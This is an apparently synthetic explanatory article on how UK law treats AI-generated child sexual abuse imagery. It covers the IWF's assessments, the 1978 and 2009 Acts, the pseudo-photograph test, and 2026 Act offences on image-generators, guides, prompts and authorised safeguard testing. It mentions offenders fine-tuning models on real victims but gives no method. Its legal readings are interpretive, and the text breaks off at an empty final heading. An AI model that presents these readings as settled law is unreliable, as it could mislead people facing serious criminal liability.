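# The Internet Watch Foundation's legal analysis of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in the UK

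## The IWF and the two laws it applies

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that looks for images and videos of child sexual abuse on the internet, assesses them against UK criminal law and tries to get illegal ones removed. In 2023 it received its first reports of images generated with artificial intelligence. It calls criminal images of this kind AI CSAM, short for AI child sexual abuse material.

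IWF analysts apply two statutes to AI-generated images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 (the 1978 Act) covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 (the 2009 Act) covers "prohibited images", meaning drawings, cartoons and other pictures that do not look like photographs. The Acts differ in the conduct they forbid, how much a prosecutor has to prove, the sentences available and the parts of the UK where they apply.

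### What the IWF does and who pays for it

The IWF has been a company since 1997 and a charity since 2004. Its income in the year to 31 March 2025 was £7.05 million, according to its *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* (2025), and most of that came from grants and from the subscriptions of its 210 members. The grants included £795,000 from Nominet, the company that runs the .uk domain registry, and £526,000, about 7 per cent of total income, from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Industry trustees hold three of the eleven board seats. The IWF also campaigns, and its accounts list the government's plan to criminalise AI models used to make abuse images among the year's achievements. The IWF is an expert body, but it also wants the law to change, which is a reason to check its statements about the law against the statutes.

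The glossary of the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) calls an image "actionable" when the charity's analysts deem it criminal under UK law, so the IWF can seek its removal. The term applies only to images, not people. The IWF prefers "perpetrator" to "offender" because it considers assigning criminality to individuals outside its remit.

An analyst's assessment is in effect an informed prediction of what a court would decide, and does not bind the court. *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, states that the court applies an objective test of indecency, taking the child's age into account. Whether the person shown is under 18 is a question of fact for the jury, and neither side may call an expert on it. A prosecution under either Act cannot start without the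 consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which a Crown Prosecutor may give.

The analysts need legal protection because downloading an indecent image counts as "making" one. The Court of Appeal held this in *R v Bowden*, on the grounds that a download creates a new copy. The IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* explains that police officers who copied a suspect's disk were then committing the same offence as the suspect. Parliament responded in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 with a defence for people who have to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The CPS's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council is meant to reassure professionals who handle the images to combat abuse that the defence protects them. The IWF cites this memorandum as the source of its standing to assess and remove the material.

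### The 1978 Act

Section 1 of the 1978 Act contains four offences. A person commits one by:

- taking an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, permitting someone to take it, or making it;
- distributing or showing it;
- possessing it with a view to its being distributed or shown;
- publishing an advertisement likely to convey that the advertiser distributes or shows such images, or intends to.

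"Distributing" includes offering an image for someone else to acquire. A defendant accused of distribution, or of possession with a view to it, has a defence if he proves either that he had a legitimate reason or that he had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect it was indecent.

As first enacted, the Act covered only photographs. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 added pseudo-photographs and the verb "to make". These changes took effect on 3 February 1995, when the concern was computer graphics and photo editing, and they are the reason the Act covers AI images. The judges in *Bowden* gave "make" its ordinary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about", which includes generating a photorealistic image with an AI model.

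Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph, so it doesn't matter how the image was made. Three further provisions matter for AI.

The first concerns age. A child is anyone under 18 (the limit was 16 until May 2004), but a generated figure has no date of birth, so the test in section 7(8) is based on appearance. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if that is the predominant impression even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. Labelling a childlike figure as an adult therefore does not help a defendant.

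Section 7(4A), in force since July 2008, extends the 1978 Act's definition of a photograph to tracings and other images that are not themselves photographs or pseudo-photographs but are derived from the whole or part of one. If a person uses software to turn an indecent photograph of a real child into something resembling a drawing, the result therefore stays under the Act and its heavier penalties, even though it no longer looks like a photograph.

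The definitions also cover data stored on a disk or in any other electronic form that can be converted into a photograph, a derived image or an indecent pseudo-photograph. An image file is therefore an offending item even when nobody has it open.

### Simple possession: the Criminal Justice Act 1988

In its 2023 summary, the IWF describes the 1978 Act as criminalising the "taking, distribution and possession" of these images. This is a simplification, because section 1 covers possession only with a view to the images being distributed or shown. Simple possession of an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph is an offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 (the 1988 Act), which uses the definitions in section 7 of the 1978 Act and carries half the maximum sentence. Section 160 has the two defences already described and a third, for a person who received the image without asking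 for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

The slip makes no difference to removal, since an image unlawful under one provision is unlawful under the other. It matters more for a defendant, though less than the statutory texts suggest, because the courts have read "making" broadly. The CPS lists opening an email attachment, downloading an image, storing it in a directory and watching a live stream as examples of making, and tells prosecutors that making will often be the better charge. Possession requires proof that the defendant knew he had the images and could access them, which is hard to show for deleted files, but a charge of making can succeed even when the file cannot be recovered. However, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Smith* that opening an attachment is no offence if the recipient did not know that it contained, or was likely to contain, an indecent image.

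### Section 62 of the 2009 Act

Indecency is enough under the 1978 Act, but section 62 of the 2009 Act, in force since April 2010, requires considerably more. According to the government's explanatory notes, an image is a "prohibited image of a child" only if it meets all of the following tests.

The image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. An image in a series that would be pornographic on its own may not be if it is an integral part of a narrative that, taken as a whole, had some other purpose. This provision could protect a graphic novel about abuse, for example.

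The image must also be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The CPS treats the first two terms as examples of obscene character rather than as separate alternatives, and gives "obscene" its ordinary dictionary meaning.

Finally, the image must either focus solely or principally on a child's intimate parts or portray one of the sexual acts listed in section 62(7). An image that does neither is not a prohibited image, even if a jury would find it offensive.

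Section 65 defines "image" to include moving and still images produced by any means, and data that can be converted into them. It applies the same test of apparent age as the 1978 Act and explicitly states that an image of a child includes an image of an imaginary child. It also excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, so the same picture cannot fall under both Acts. Whether an AI image falls under the 1978 Act or section 65 depends on whether it looks like a photograph, which the IWF's analysts find quite difficult to judge.

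Section 63 of the 2009 Act exempts images in a recording of a classified work, meaning a video work certified under the Video Recordings Act 1984. The exemption does not cover an extract if it must reasonably be assumed that someone took it from the work solely or principally for sexual arousal. The defences in section 64 match those for simple possession under the 1988 Act, and the defendant must again prove them.

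Section 62 criminalises only possession. It has no equivalent of the making and distributing offences in section 1 of the 1978 Act. The IWF blurs this distinction when it discusses *R v Freeman* (2011), which it calls the first prosecution under the 2009 Act for drawings. It describes the conviction as one for "making" them and concludes that distributing such content is also an offence, but neither point follows from section 62.

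The Obscene Publications Act 1959, which punishes publishing material likely to "deprave and corrupt" its audience, fills part of the gap. Childlight (2025), a child-protection research institute that reviewed UK legislation on AI-generated abuse material, concludes that distributing prohibited images would be an offence under the Act. Childlight calls the Act UK-wide, but it applies only in England and Wales. Making a non-photographic image is still not a crime there, and Childlight recommends an amendment. However, a person who makes an image and keeps the file also possesses it, which narrows the gap in practice.

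The maximum sentences reflect the same ranking. They apply to conviction on indictment, which means in the Crown Court. Magistrates' courts have lower limits.

| Provision | Conduct | Maximum prison term | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 Act, section 1 | Taking, making, distributing, showing or advertising indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs, or possessing them with a view to distribution or showing | 10 years | England and Wales |
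| 1988 Act, section 160 | Simple possession of an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph | 5 years | England and Wales |
| 2009 Act, section 62 | Possession of a prohibited image | 3 years | England, Wales and Northern Ireland |

Someone who generates one image and keeps it risks up to ten years in prison if it looks like a photograph and up to three if it does not. Which Act applies also affects removal. The IWF aims to disrupt child sexual abuse content hosted anywhere in the world, but to remove non-photographic content only when it is hosted in the UK. In 2024, 987 of the 291,273 reports it confirmed as criminal involved content hosted on UK servers.

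### Is AI CSAM illegal whether or not it is photorealistic?

According to a footnote in the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), UK law prohibits AI CSAM whether or not it looks like a photograph, and however it was made. The second point is correct because both Acts cover images made by any method. The CPS tells prosecutors the same.

Whether the footnote is right about photorealism depends largely on what "AI CSAM" means. In 2023 the IWF defined it as criminal images, which would make the footnote true by definition. In 2026 it used the term for any AI-generated image or video depicting the sexual abuse of children, which makes the footnote a substantive claim about the law. For England, Wales and Northern Ireland, that claim is roughly correct for possession, because most non-photographic images that depict abuse will probably meet the tests in section 62. Some will not, because they are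 indecent without being obscene or fall outside the closed list. Such an image is criminal if it looks like a photograph but lawful to possess if it looks like a cartoon.

Childlight also notes that the 1978 Act does not mention imaginary children, so a defendant could argue that a wholly synthetic photorealistic image, one that depicts no identifiable real child, is not a pseudo-photograph "of a child". Childlight thinks courts should reject this argument because of the Act's protective purpose, but it would like Parliament to settle the point. The risk seems small, because the test in section 7(8) is the impression an image conveys, and the IWF, in its account of *Bowden*, takes the view that a pseudo-photograph need not be based on a real person. A defendant who won the argument might still be convicted. The 2009 Act excludes only images that the 1978 Act covers, so the image would fall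 under section 62, which expressly includes imaginary children.

The IWF's statement does not hold in Scotland, which has no such fallback. The Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982 does cover photorealistic images, through its own offences on indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, including simple possession. But section 62 of the 2009 Act does not extend to Scotland, and Childlight found no Scottish offence of making or possessing non-photographic images of this kind. Childlight calls this the largest gap in the UK and recommends that the Scottish Government legislate.

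Childlight rates Northern Ireland's law the strongest of the four nations, partly because its sexual offences legislation might cover the making of non-photographic images. That argument looks weak for AI imagery, because the offences consist of causing, controlling or arranging a child's involvement in an indecent image, and a wholly synthetic image involves no child.

Parliament has since legislated on AI tools without closing the Scottish gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 (the 2026 Act) creates offences concerning "CSA image-generators", which are things made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. It defines "CSA image" separately for each legal system. The definitions for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland include photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, while the Scottish definition, in section 74, covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. None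 of these provisions was in force in August 2026. Once they are, the Act will criminalise possession of a tool built solely to produce cartoon images of child abuse in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland.

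## When an AI image counts as a pseudo-photograph

An AI image falls under the 1978 Act if it is indecent, shows a child and "appears to be a photograph". The IWF treats the last criterion as key, and its analysts judge it by looking at the image, without needing to know what software produced the image or whether the child exists.

Prosecutors do not have to prove whether a photorealistic image came from an AI model, and a defendant gains nothing by arguing that it did, because section 1 covers both photographs and pseudo-photographs. This spares the courts a technical dispute that would be hard to settle. Rackham (2025), of Greater Manchester Police, reports in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* that a national pilot of AI-detection tools, which the force helped to set up, has had mixed results. Visual inspection is also becoming less useful. IWF analysts used to mention an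 overly polished look as a sign of AI, but that sign is no longer reliable, according to the IWF's data page for 2025, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Police still need to know whether there is a child to find, so the IWF tags the images it identifies as AI-generated. It thinks it is unlikely to send police looking for a child who does not exist, because it refers a case only when it has identifying details such as a name or a school, which AI images usually lack.

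### How an analyst decides

One analyst who worked on the IWF's 2023 study listed the questions as "Is it a child? Is it actionable? Is it photorealistic?" The legal tests fit a similar order:

1. **Child or adult.** The analyst asks whether the person shown gives the impression of being under 18.
2. **Indecent or not.** Most rejected images fail here. Of the 8,130 images that analysts assessed and found non-criminal in 2023, 4,340 showed children but no sexual activity.
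3. **Photographic or not.** The analyst asks whether the image appears to be a photograph.
4. **Which Act.** If it does, indecency is enough and the 1978 Act applies. If it does not, the analyst has to return to the content and apply the stricter tests in section 62 of the 2009 Act.

In 2023 analysts rejected 1,634 non-photographic images and found only 416 criminal, although the rejected images included pictures of adults.

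### Block lists and removal

The IWF lists an image differently depending on which Act applies. It adds realistic images to its URL List of web addresses and its Hash List of digital fingerprints, which identify copies of an image. It adds prohibited images to the NPI List, a separate list for non-photographic imagery.

The IWF aims to remove non-photographic content only from UK servers, where AI CSAM seldom turns up. Its analysts first actioned a UK-hosted page of AI CSAM in March 2024, according to the IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024). When the IWF classifies an AI image as non-photographic, it will therefore often list the image without pursuing its removal. Even photorealistic AI images can take longer to remove than photographs, because countries differ in how they treat computer-generated material.

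Whether an image counts as a pseudo-photograph also affects the IWF's statistics. In its 2023 study, the IWF graded pseudo-photographs by severity and recorded the apparent age and sex of the children. It did not do this for prohibited images, citing the limits of its remit.

### Hard cases

**A semi-realistic render.** The CPS suggests that prosecutors ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, an academic article critical of the 1978 Act, describes most earlier computer-generated images as good but still recognisable as drawings or renderings, which would usually fail this test. It says the latest ones, particularly deepfakes, probably pass. For borderline images, the result depends on the viewer, and one IWF analyst reported asking colleagues for their opinions on the stranger ones. Because the two Acts do not overlap,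 a section 62 charge should fail if the image turns out to be a pseudo-photograph, which is a reason to charge the two offences as alternatives.

The nearest authority on an image with visible errors is *Goodland v DPP*, which the Divisional Court decided in March 2000 (reported as *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions*). Goodland had taped part of one photograph to another. Neither was illegal on its own, but magistrates in Bristol convicted him of making an indecent pseudo-photograph. The Divisional Court allowed his appeal because the taped item did not appear to be a photograph. According to the law firm Swan Turton's note on the case, *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph*, a photocopy of the item might have qualified, even though it would plainly not have been a genuine photograph.

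For AI images, the point about the photocopy is more useful than the decision itself. It implies that an image can appear to be a photograph even if it deceives no one. An image with a misaligned background should therefore still count if it otherwise looks photographic, although *Goodland* does not settle how many errors are too many. The IWF describes the law more strictly on its 2025 page, saying that AI images are treated as photographs when they "cannot be distinguished from real photographs". The Act does not require that, and neither did the IWF in 2023, when it found that most AI CSAM was realistic enough to be treated as real CSAM but that only the most convincing examples were indistinguishable from it.

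When a figure's age is uncertain, a jury can judge it for itself, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v Land* (1997). The IWF's analysts are more cautious and do not count an image as criminal if they cannot tell whether it shows a child or an adult. They set aside 390 images for this reason in 2023 and 248 in a second study in 2024. A jury might have convicted on some of them, so the IWF's totals probably leave out a few criminal images.

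**An edited photograph of a real child** is a pseudo-photograph if it still looks like a photograph. *R v Jaycock* (2024) concerned composites combining lawfully held photographs of children with pornographic images of adults. *Matthew Ness appears in key judgment in R v Jaycock* (2024), a summary by 5SAH, the chambers of a barrister in the case, describes them as pseudo-photographs. The appeal was about sentence, so it did not test the definition.

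An image that looks like a cartoon may still count as an indecent photograph, depending on how it was made. In *R v Nelson*, a Greater Manchester Police case that ended in 2024, the defendant had used software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. These did not look realistic enough to be pseudo-photographs, so police and the CPS relied on section 7(4A) of the 1978 Act, which covers images derived from photographs. Under the criteria they agreed, which Rackham sets out, an image counted as an indecent photograph if investigators could trace it to a real photograph, or if files or messages showed that it came from one they did not have. They judged the rest by appearance. On this basis they classified 1,807 images that Nelson had made and 119 that he had distributed as indecent photographs. Another 1,391 had no traceable source and remained prohibited images.

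Rackham overstates the outcome in calling it a "landmark ruling" and "stated case law", because Nelson pleaded guilty and a guilty plea in the Crown Court does not bind other courts. The reading of section 7(4A) is still sound, since the section's words plainly cover such images. Under that reading, two pictures in the same style can fall under different Acts because of evidence found on a suspect's computer. IWF analysts work from what is online, so they will seldom have that evidence and will presumably treat both as prohibited images.

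### The IWF's counts

The IWF first tried to sort AI images between the two Acts on a large scale when it studied a single dark web forum in September 2023. It found 20,254 AI-generated images posted there that month. It excluded 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly not criminal, and 12 analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing the other 11,108, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,562 to be criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 to be prohibited images. Together, these made up about 27 per cent of the assessed images, and 86 per cent of them fell under the 1978 Act.

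The IWF warned that it had surveyed only one forum, whose users leaned towards less severe imagery and towards images of girls. Large batches of images also came from the same few people, so their tastes and skills could have shifted the results considerably.

The IWF returned to the forum in March and April 2024 and assessed 12,148 images after removing duplicates. It found that 3,512 were criminal. It also reported that 90 per cent of all the images assessed, including lawful ones, were realistic enough to fall under the 1978 Act, up from 82 per cent in 2023. Among the criminal images, the share was 85 per cent, slightly lower than before, so the whole measured increase came from images that were not criminal. The samples also differed, because in 2023 analysts had assessed only the images most likely to be criminal. Pseudo-photographs may well have become more convincing since then, but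 counting the images that pass a threshold would not show this.

The figures for 2025 come from the IWF's hotline, which handles reports from the public and also searches for material. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 8,029 realistic images and videos from 491 reports, plus 82 prohibited items.

| Source | Under the 1978 Act | Under the 2009 Act | Share under the 1978 Act |
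|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, September 2023 (images) | 2,562 | 416 | 86% |
| Forum, March–April 2024 (images) | 2,985 | 527 | 85% |
| Hotline, 2025 (images and videos) | 8,029 | 82 | 99% |
| Hotline, 2025 (images only) | 4,586 | 81 | 98% |

The forum and hotline figures were collected differently, so the rise from 85 to 99 per cent does not show that non-photographic AI images have almost disappeared. The forum studies covered one site for a month at a time. Hotline totals depend on what the public reports and, as the IWF acknowledges, on where its analysts look. In 2023 the IWF said that it had generally aimed its own searches at pseudo-photographs rather than prohibited images, which would raise the share of photorealistic material it found.

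The hotline figures also combine opposite trends for videos and still images. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 per cent rise in realistic AI images and videos between 2024 and 2025. All of that growth was in video, which went from 13 items to 3,443. The IWF's total of 15,036 for the two years implies that there were about 7,000 still images in 2024 and roughly a third fewer in 2025.

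The count has since risen again. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as meeting the legal definition of child sexual abuse, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated child sexual abuse images Surge 40%*, gives 4,512 for the whole of 2025, while the IWF's own page gives 4,586. By either figure, the total for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025, but not that for all of 2024. The press reports do not count prohibited images separately, so they do not show what share of the 2026 images fell under the 1978 Act.

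### Should the two laws be merged?

In 2023 the IWF suggested there was an argument for combining the two laws, because analysts were spending a lot of time deciding which one applied. That decision depended on whether an individual assessor thought an image appeared to be a photograph.

The IWF nevertheless did not recommend a merger. It expected one to create new difficulties, and pointed out that AI CSAM would still have a different legal status in other countries. It considered specific amendments beyond the scope of its report and wanted a review first, with advice from the police. The College of Policing's course on grading images did not yet cover AI. The IWF did ask the Ministry of Justice to review the laws that apply to removal, but a merger was not among the four new recommendations it made to the government in 2024.

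A merged offence would also need a threshold. An indecency test alone would cover drawings and cartoons that are lawful today, while applying the section 62 tests to everything would legalise some indecent photographs of real children. A single Act could keep both thresholds, but analysts would still have to sort images as they do now. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* proposes replacing the 1978 Act offences with three, covering access, distribution and production. That might simplify charging, but it would keep pseudo-photographs as a category separate from drawings.

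Growing realism has probably made the question less pressing for the IWF, whose hotline recorded only 82 prohibited AI items in 2025. But the question still arises, and the IWF doubts that the realistic share will ever reach 100 per cent because some people prefer cartoon styles. The average time to sort an image rose from 28 to 39 seconds between the two forum studies, although this may be because analysts also had to sort the non-criminal images of children in 2024. Police can also face far more prohibited images than the hotline does. The Nelson investigation alone left 1,391 images in that category, about 17 times the hotline's total for 2025.

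## Gaps in the law on models, prompts and guides

The 1978 and 2009 Acts deal with images. When the IWF reviewed the law in 2023, neither Act covered AI models trained to produce abuse images, or guides explaining how to get such images from a model. The IWF thought guides would be easy to add to the law, but was unsure whether anyone could draft a workable offence for models. Parliament addressed both gaps in the 2026 Act.

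### Guides

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 created the offence of possessing a paedophile manual, which covers any item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The original definition of abuse included offences under section 1 of the 1978 Act involving indecent photographs, but expressly excluded those involving pseudo-photographs. A guide to generating photorealistic AI CSAM therefore fell outside the section, even though a person who followed it risked ten years in prison. Guides to making prohibited images fell outside it too, as the Home Office notes in its factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

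In 2023 the IWF classed this gap as "low priority but easy to solve", because Parliament only had to add pseudo-photographs to the definition. Parliament had already accepted in 2015, for guides to abusing real children, that people could be punished for having a text, whatever they did with it. One could object to that principle, but the IWF was only asking Parliament to extend an offence that already relied on it.

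The gap may also have been slightly narrower than the IWF thought. The Home Office factsheet mentions a guide, found in May 2023, on how to build models from existing abuse images. Since downloading a real abuse image counts as making an indecent photograph, a guide that told readers to collect such images arguably already fell under section 69.

The IWF first tried to change the law through the Criminal Justice Bill. In a briefing for the second reading in November 2023, the IWF (2023) asked MPs to seek an extra line in the Bill's sentencing clauses, an unusual place for a new offence. At the report stage in May 2024, it supported New Clause 25, which would have extended the section 69 offence to guides on creating child sexual abuse material. The Conservative MP Vicky Ford tabled the clause, and 11 other MPs from both main parties backed it. The IWF's *Briefing from the Internet Watch Foundation*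 describes section 69 as prohibiting the creation, distribution and use of manuals, but the offence is possessing them.

The Bill fell when the Prime Minister called the 2024 general election. In July 2024 the IWF wrote that the amendment had been "due to make it into law", but its own account does not support so strong a claim. Labour's frontbench had spoken in favour, while the Conservatives had said only that they intended to bring amendments back at a later stage. The new Labour government took up the idea in February 2025, when the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced offences covering AI manuals and AI models. The IWF (2025) presented this as the result of its campaign.

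Section 75 of the 2026 Act rewrites the definition for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It adds "creating CSA images" to the offence, drops the exclusion of pseudo-photographs and covers guidance on creating a prohibited image. Parliament went further than the IWF's July 2024 recommendation, which had mentioned only "pseudo images". As a result, possessing instructions for making a prohibited image will be an offence in England and Wales, although making the image is not an offence in itself.

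Section 76 gives Scotland its own offence, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Scottish definition leaves out prohibited images but expressly covers guidance on committing the new image-generator offence, which the English definition does not mention. In England, a guide to training a model would probably still count as guidance on creating the images the model was meant to produce, but a prosecutor would have to argue that.

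### Models: the IWF's doubts and how they faded

A fine-tuned model is an AI model trained further on a small set of examples to change what it produces. In 2023 the IWF saw two difficulties with criminalising models fine-tuned on abuse images. Possessing or even creating one could be seen as mere preparation for a crime. It was also unclear how a prosecutor would prove that a model had been trained on abuse images and was intended to produce more.

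The IWF countered that general-purpose software and the other things a perpetrator needs have widespread legitimate uses, but that it was hard to think of any for a model fine-tuned on abuse images. It argued that these models would spread if they stayed lawful. It was also unsure whether it, or any regulator or police force, could ask an ordinary model-sharing website to remove one.

The IWF identified two partial routes to removal. If someone had posted a model alongside criminal preview images, the IWF could act against the images, but this did not help when a model was posted without them. The IWF also suggested "more tentatively" that providing a model might count as encouraging an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. This route would have been awkward for the charity because encouragement depends on what the supplier intended or believed, and the IWF assesses images rather than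 people.

The IWF did not suggest that a model counts as "data" that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph, which would have brought it under the 1978 Act. The Home Office evidently did not think so either, since its factsheet describes fine-tuned models as not illegal under existing law. In 2023 the IWF reached no conclusion on whether creating an offence was desirable or even possible.

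By July 2024 the IWF was sure that it wanted a new offence but had not settled on what the offence should be. It had found extensive evidence of people sharing models of specific children, including known victims, and it recommended an offence of using "personal data or digital information" to create models or files that facilitate the creation of AI CSAM. This wording covered any data, so it avoided the problem of proving what was in the training data. However, it covered only creating a model, not possessing one. *One Step Ahead*, the IWF's manifesto for the new Parliament, instead called for a ban on models trained or fine-tuned on illegal images of children, which would have brought back the problem of proof.

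### Section 72 of the 2026 Act

Parliament solved the drafting problem by defining the offence by what a thing is for. Section 72 inserts a new section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales. A person commits the offence by:

- making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images";
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

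A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for making an indecent pseudo-photograph. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

Under this test, a prosecutor could show a model's purpose from its name, its description, the images it produces or its maker's messages, without having to prove what it was trained on. A model can qualify even if it was trained entirely on lawful images. Accidentally including some abuse images in the training data is not enough to make a general-purpose model qualify.

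The 2026 Act largely accepts the IWF's point about preparation but criminalises the preparation anyway. A person can commit the possession offence without generating an image or intending to. This is easier to justify for something with no innocent use than for something with many, so much depends on how courts interpret "made or adapted". The maximum sentences for non-photographic material are also inconsistent. Possessing a tool built to make prohibited images will carry up to five years, while possessing the images carries up to three.

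The accused has to prove any defence. Someone charged with possession can show that the item arrived unrequested and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing, supplying or offering it can show that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence applies to making or adapting it, presumably because a person can hardly make something for a purpose without knowing what it is. Further defences cover acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime or for criminal proceedings, as well as acts by the intelligence agencies and by Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work. There is no "legitimate reason" defence like the one in the older image offences, so an academic who keeps a fine-tuned model for research would have to argue that the research served to prevent or investigate crime.

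Internet service providers, a term that includes websites, do not commit the offence by merely transmitting or temporarily storing what users send, subject to conditions. A website that hosts a user's upload is also protected if it did not know the upload was an image-generator and, on finding out, promptly removed it or disabled access to it. Once section 72 is in force, a model-sharing site could therefore lose its protection if it learns from an IWF notice that it is hosting an image-generator and does nothing, which probably matters more to the IWF than the prison sentences do. Directors and managers can be personally liable if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. The offence also covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but a foreign company running a foreign site would be harder to reach.

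### How the "made or adapted" test would apply

The offence would most clearly cover a model fine-tuned on a known victim. Home Office officials cite a webpage with links to optimised models of 128 named victims, and people who make, hold or supply such models would commit the offence. It should also cover a file that supplies only the child's likeness and needs another program to work, because the section includes "facilitating". The result is less certain for a model that reproduces the face of a child who is not a known victim, because somebody could have made it for an innocent purpose and the prosecution would need evidence that they did not.

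**A general-purpose model that can be misused** falls outside section 72 because it can produce illegal images but was not made for that purpose. The Home Office factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". However, the Act contains no exemption for developers. Only the wording of the test protects them, and a developer who built a model for this use would be guilty. Under the same wording, a person who keeps an unmodified general-purpose model and intends to misuse it commits no offence until they generate an illegal image. This is presumably why the IWF did not regard the new offence as enough. When it welcomed the announcement in February 2025, it also asked for regulatory oversight of AI models before release, with protections built into closed-source models from the outset.

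The law is harder to apply to **an image service sold as adult pornography**. If the operator built it to produce images of children, calling it an adult service makes no difference, because the test concerns what the service is for and the definition of a CSA image depends on how old the person appears to be. If the operator built a genuine adult service and later learned that some customers were misusing it, that knowledge alone would not change what the service was made for. Adding features to attract those customers would look like adapting it for that use. Section 77 creates a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, of providing or helping to run an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, but indifference would not amount to intention. Customers would be liable for the images they made, but it is doubtful that using a service remotely counts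 as "possessing" it.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text a user gives an AI model to say what it should produce. The IWF does not appear to have sought a separate offence for prompts. In 2023 it recommended outlawing the exchange of "hints and tips" and manuals on generating this material. Its November 2023 briefing mentioned prompts only in describing a manual that helped offenders to refine them. By July 2024 the IWF had narrowed its request to extending section 69 to cover manuals "which exchange hints and tips". Parliament did that, but section 69 remains an offence of possession, so exchanging tips is not an offence in itself, although someone who sends written tips will usually possess them too.

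Whether the new offences cover a saved prompt is untested. Read literally, section 72 might cover one, because a text file is "information in electronic form" and a prompt written to produce an abuse image is arguably made to facilitate its creation. If so, a person could face five years in prison for keeping such a prompt.

There are good reasons to doubt that section 72 covers prompts. The section prohibits a "CSA image-generator", and a prompt generates nothing without a model. The Home Office describes the offence as aimed at people who optimise models. If prompts were covered because they are information made to facilitate the creation of images, electronic guides would be covered too. There would then have been little need for a separate offence on guides, and in Scotland the same document would carry five years under one section and three under the other. Overlapping offences are common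 in British law, so this is not conclusive, but a court would probably want clearer words before treating text as a generator.

Under section 75, a court would have to decide whether a prompt is "advice or guidance". A bare prompt is an instruction to a machine, and advice normally has a human reader. A collection of prompts with notes on which ones work is much closer to a guide, and a court could well treat it as one. Most prosecutions are unlikely to depend on this. If a prompt has produced an illegal image, it is simpler to base the charge on the image, and if the model refused, prosecutors could consider a charge of attempt.

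### Testing models without committing an offence

"Making" is so broad under the 1978 Act that an AI developer who tested whether a model would produce abuse images, by trying to generate them, would have made an indecent pseudo-photograph if the model produced one. Developers could have tried to rely on the existing defence for making an image to prevent or investigate crime, but they would have had to prove it after being charged. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk. It adds that they could not identify when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

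The Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of suspected image-generators. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced government amendments in the Lords that replaced it with a wider one (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new power would also cover other forms of abuse, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

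Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. Testers could investigate whether someone had built a tool to make illegal material, or test whether an ordinary model could be used to make it. Mainstream developers need the second kind of test. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover, including those on indecent images, prohibited images, image-generators and manuals. The regulations can attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and can make breach of a condition an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation.

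A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is to work with the Home Office to consult experts on safeguards meant to stop material leaking and protect researchers' wellbeing. Section 111 does not require developers to test, and a developer has no protection under the section until regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised it.

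### Nudify tools and chatbots

The IWF also asked for action on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into nude ones, and on chatbots that simulate sexual communication with a child. Section 99 makes it an offence to make or supply a nudify tool, with a maximum sentence of three years, but does not cover possession. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for this use, which is a more explicit test than the one in section 72. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports a new offence of creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and a power to regulate illegal AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act 2023. The amendment the IWF supported in 2024 would also have criminalised using such a chatbot.

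### What is in force

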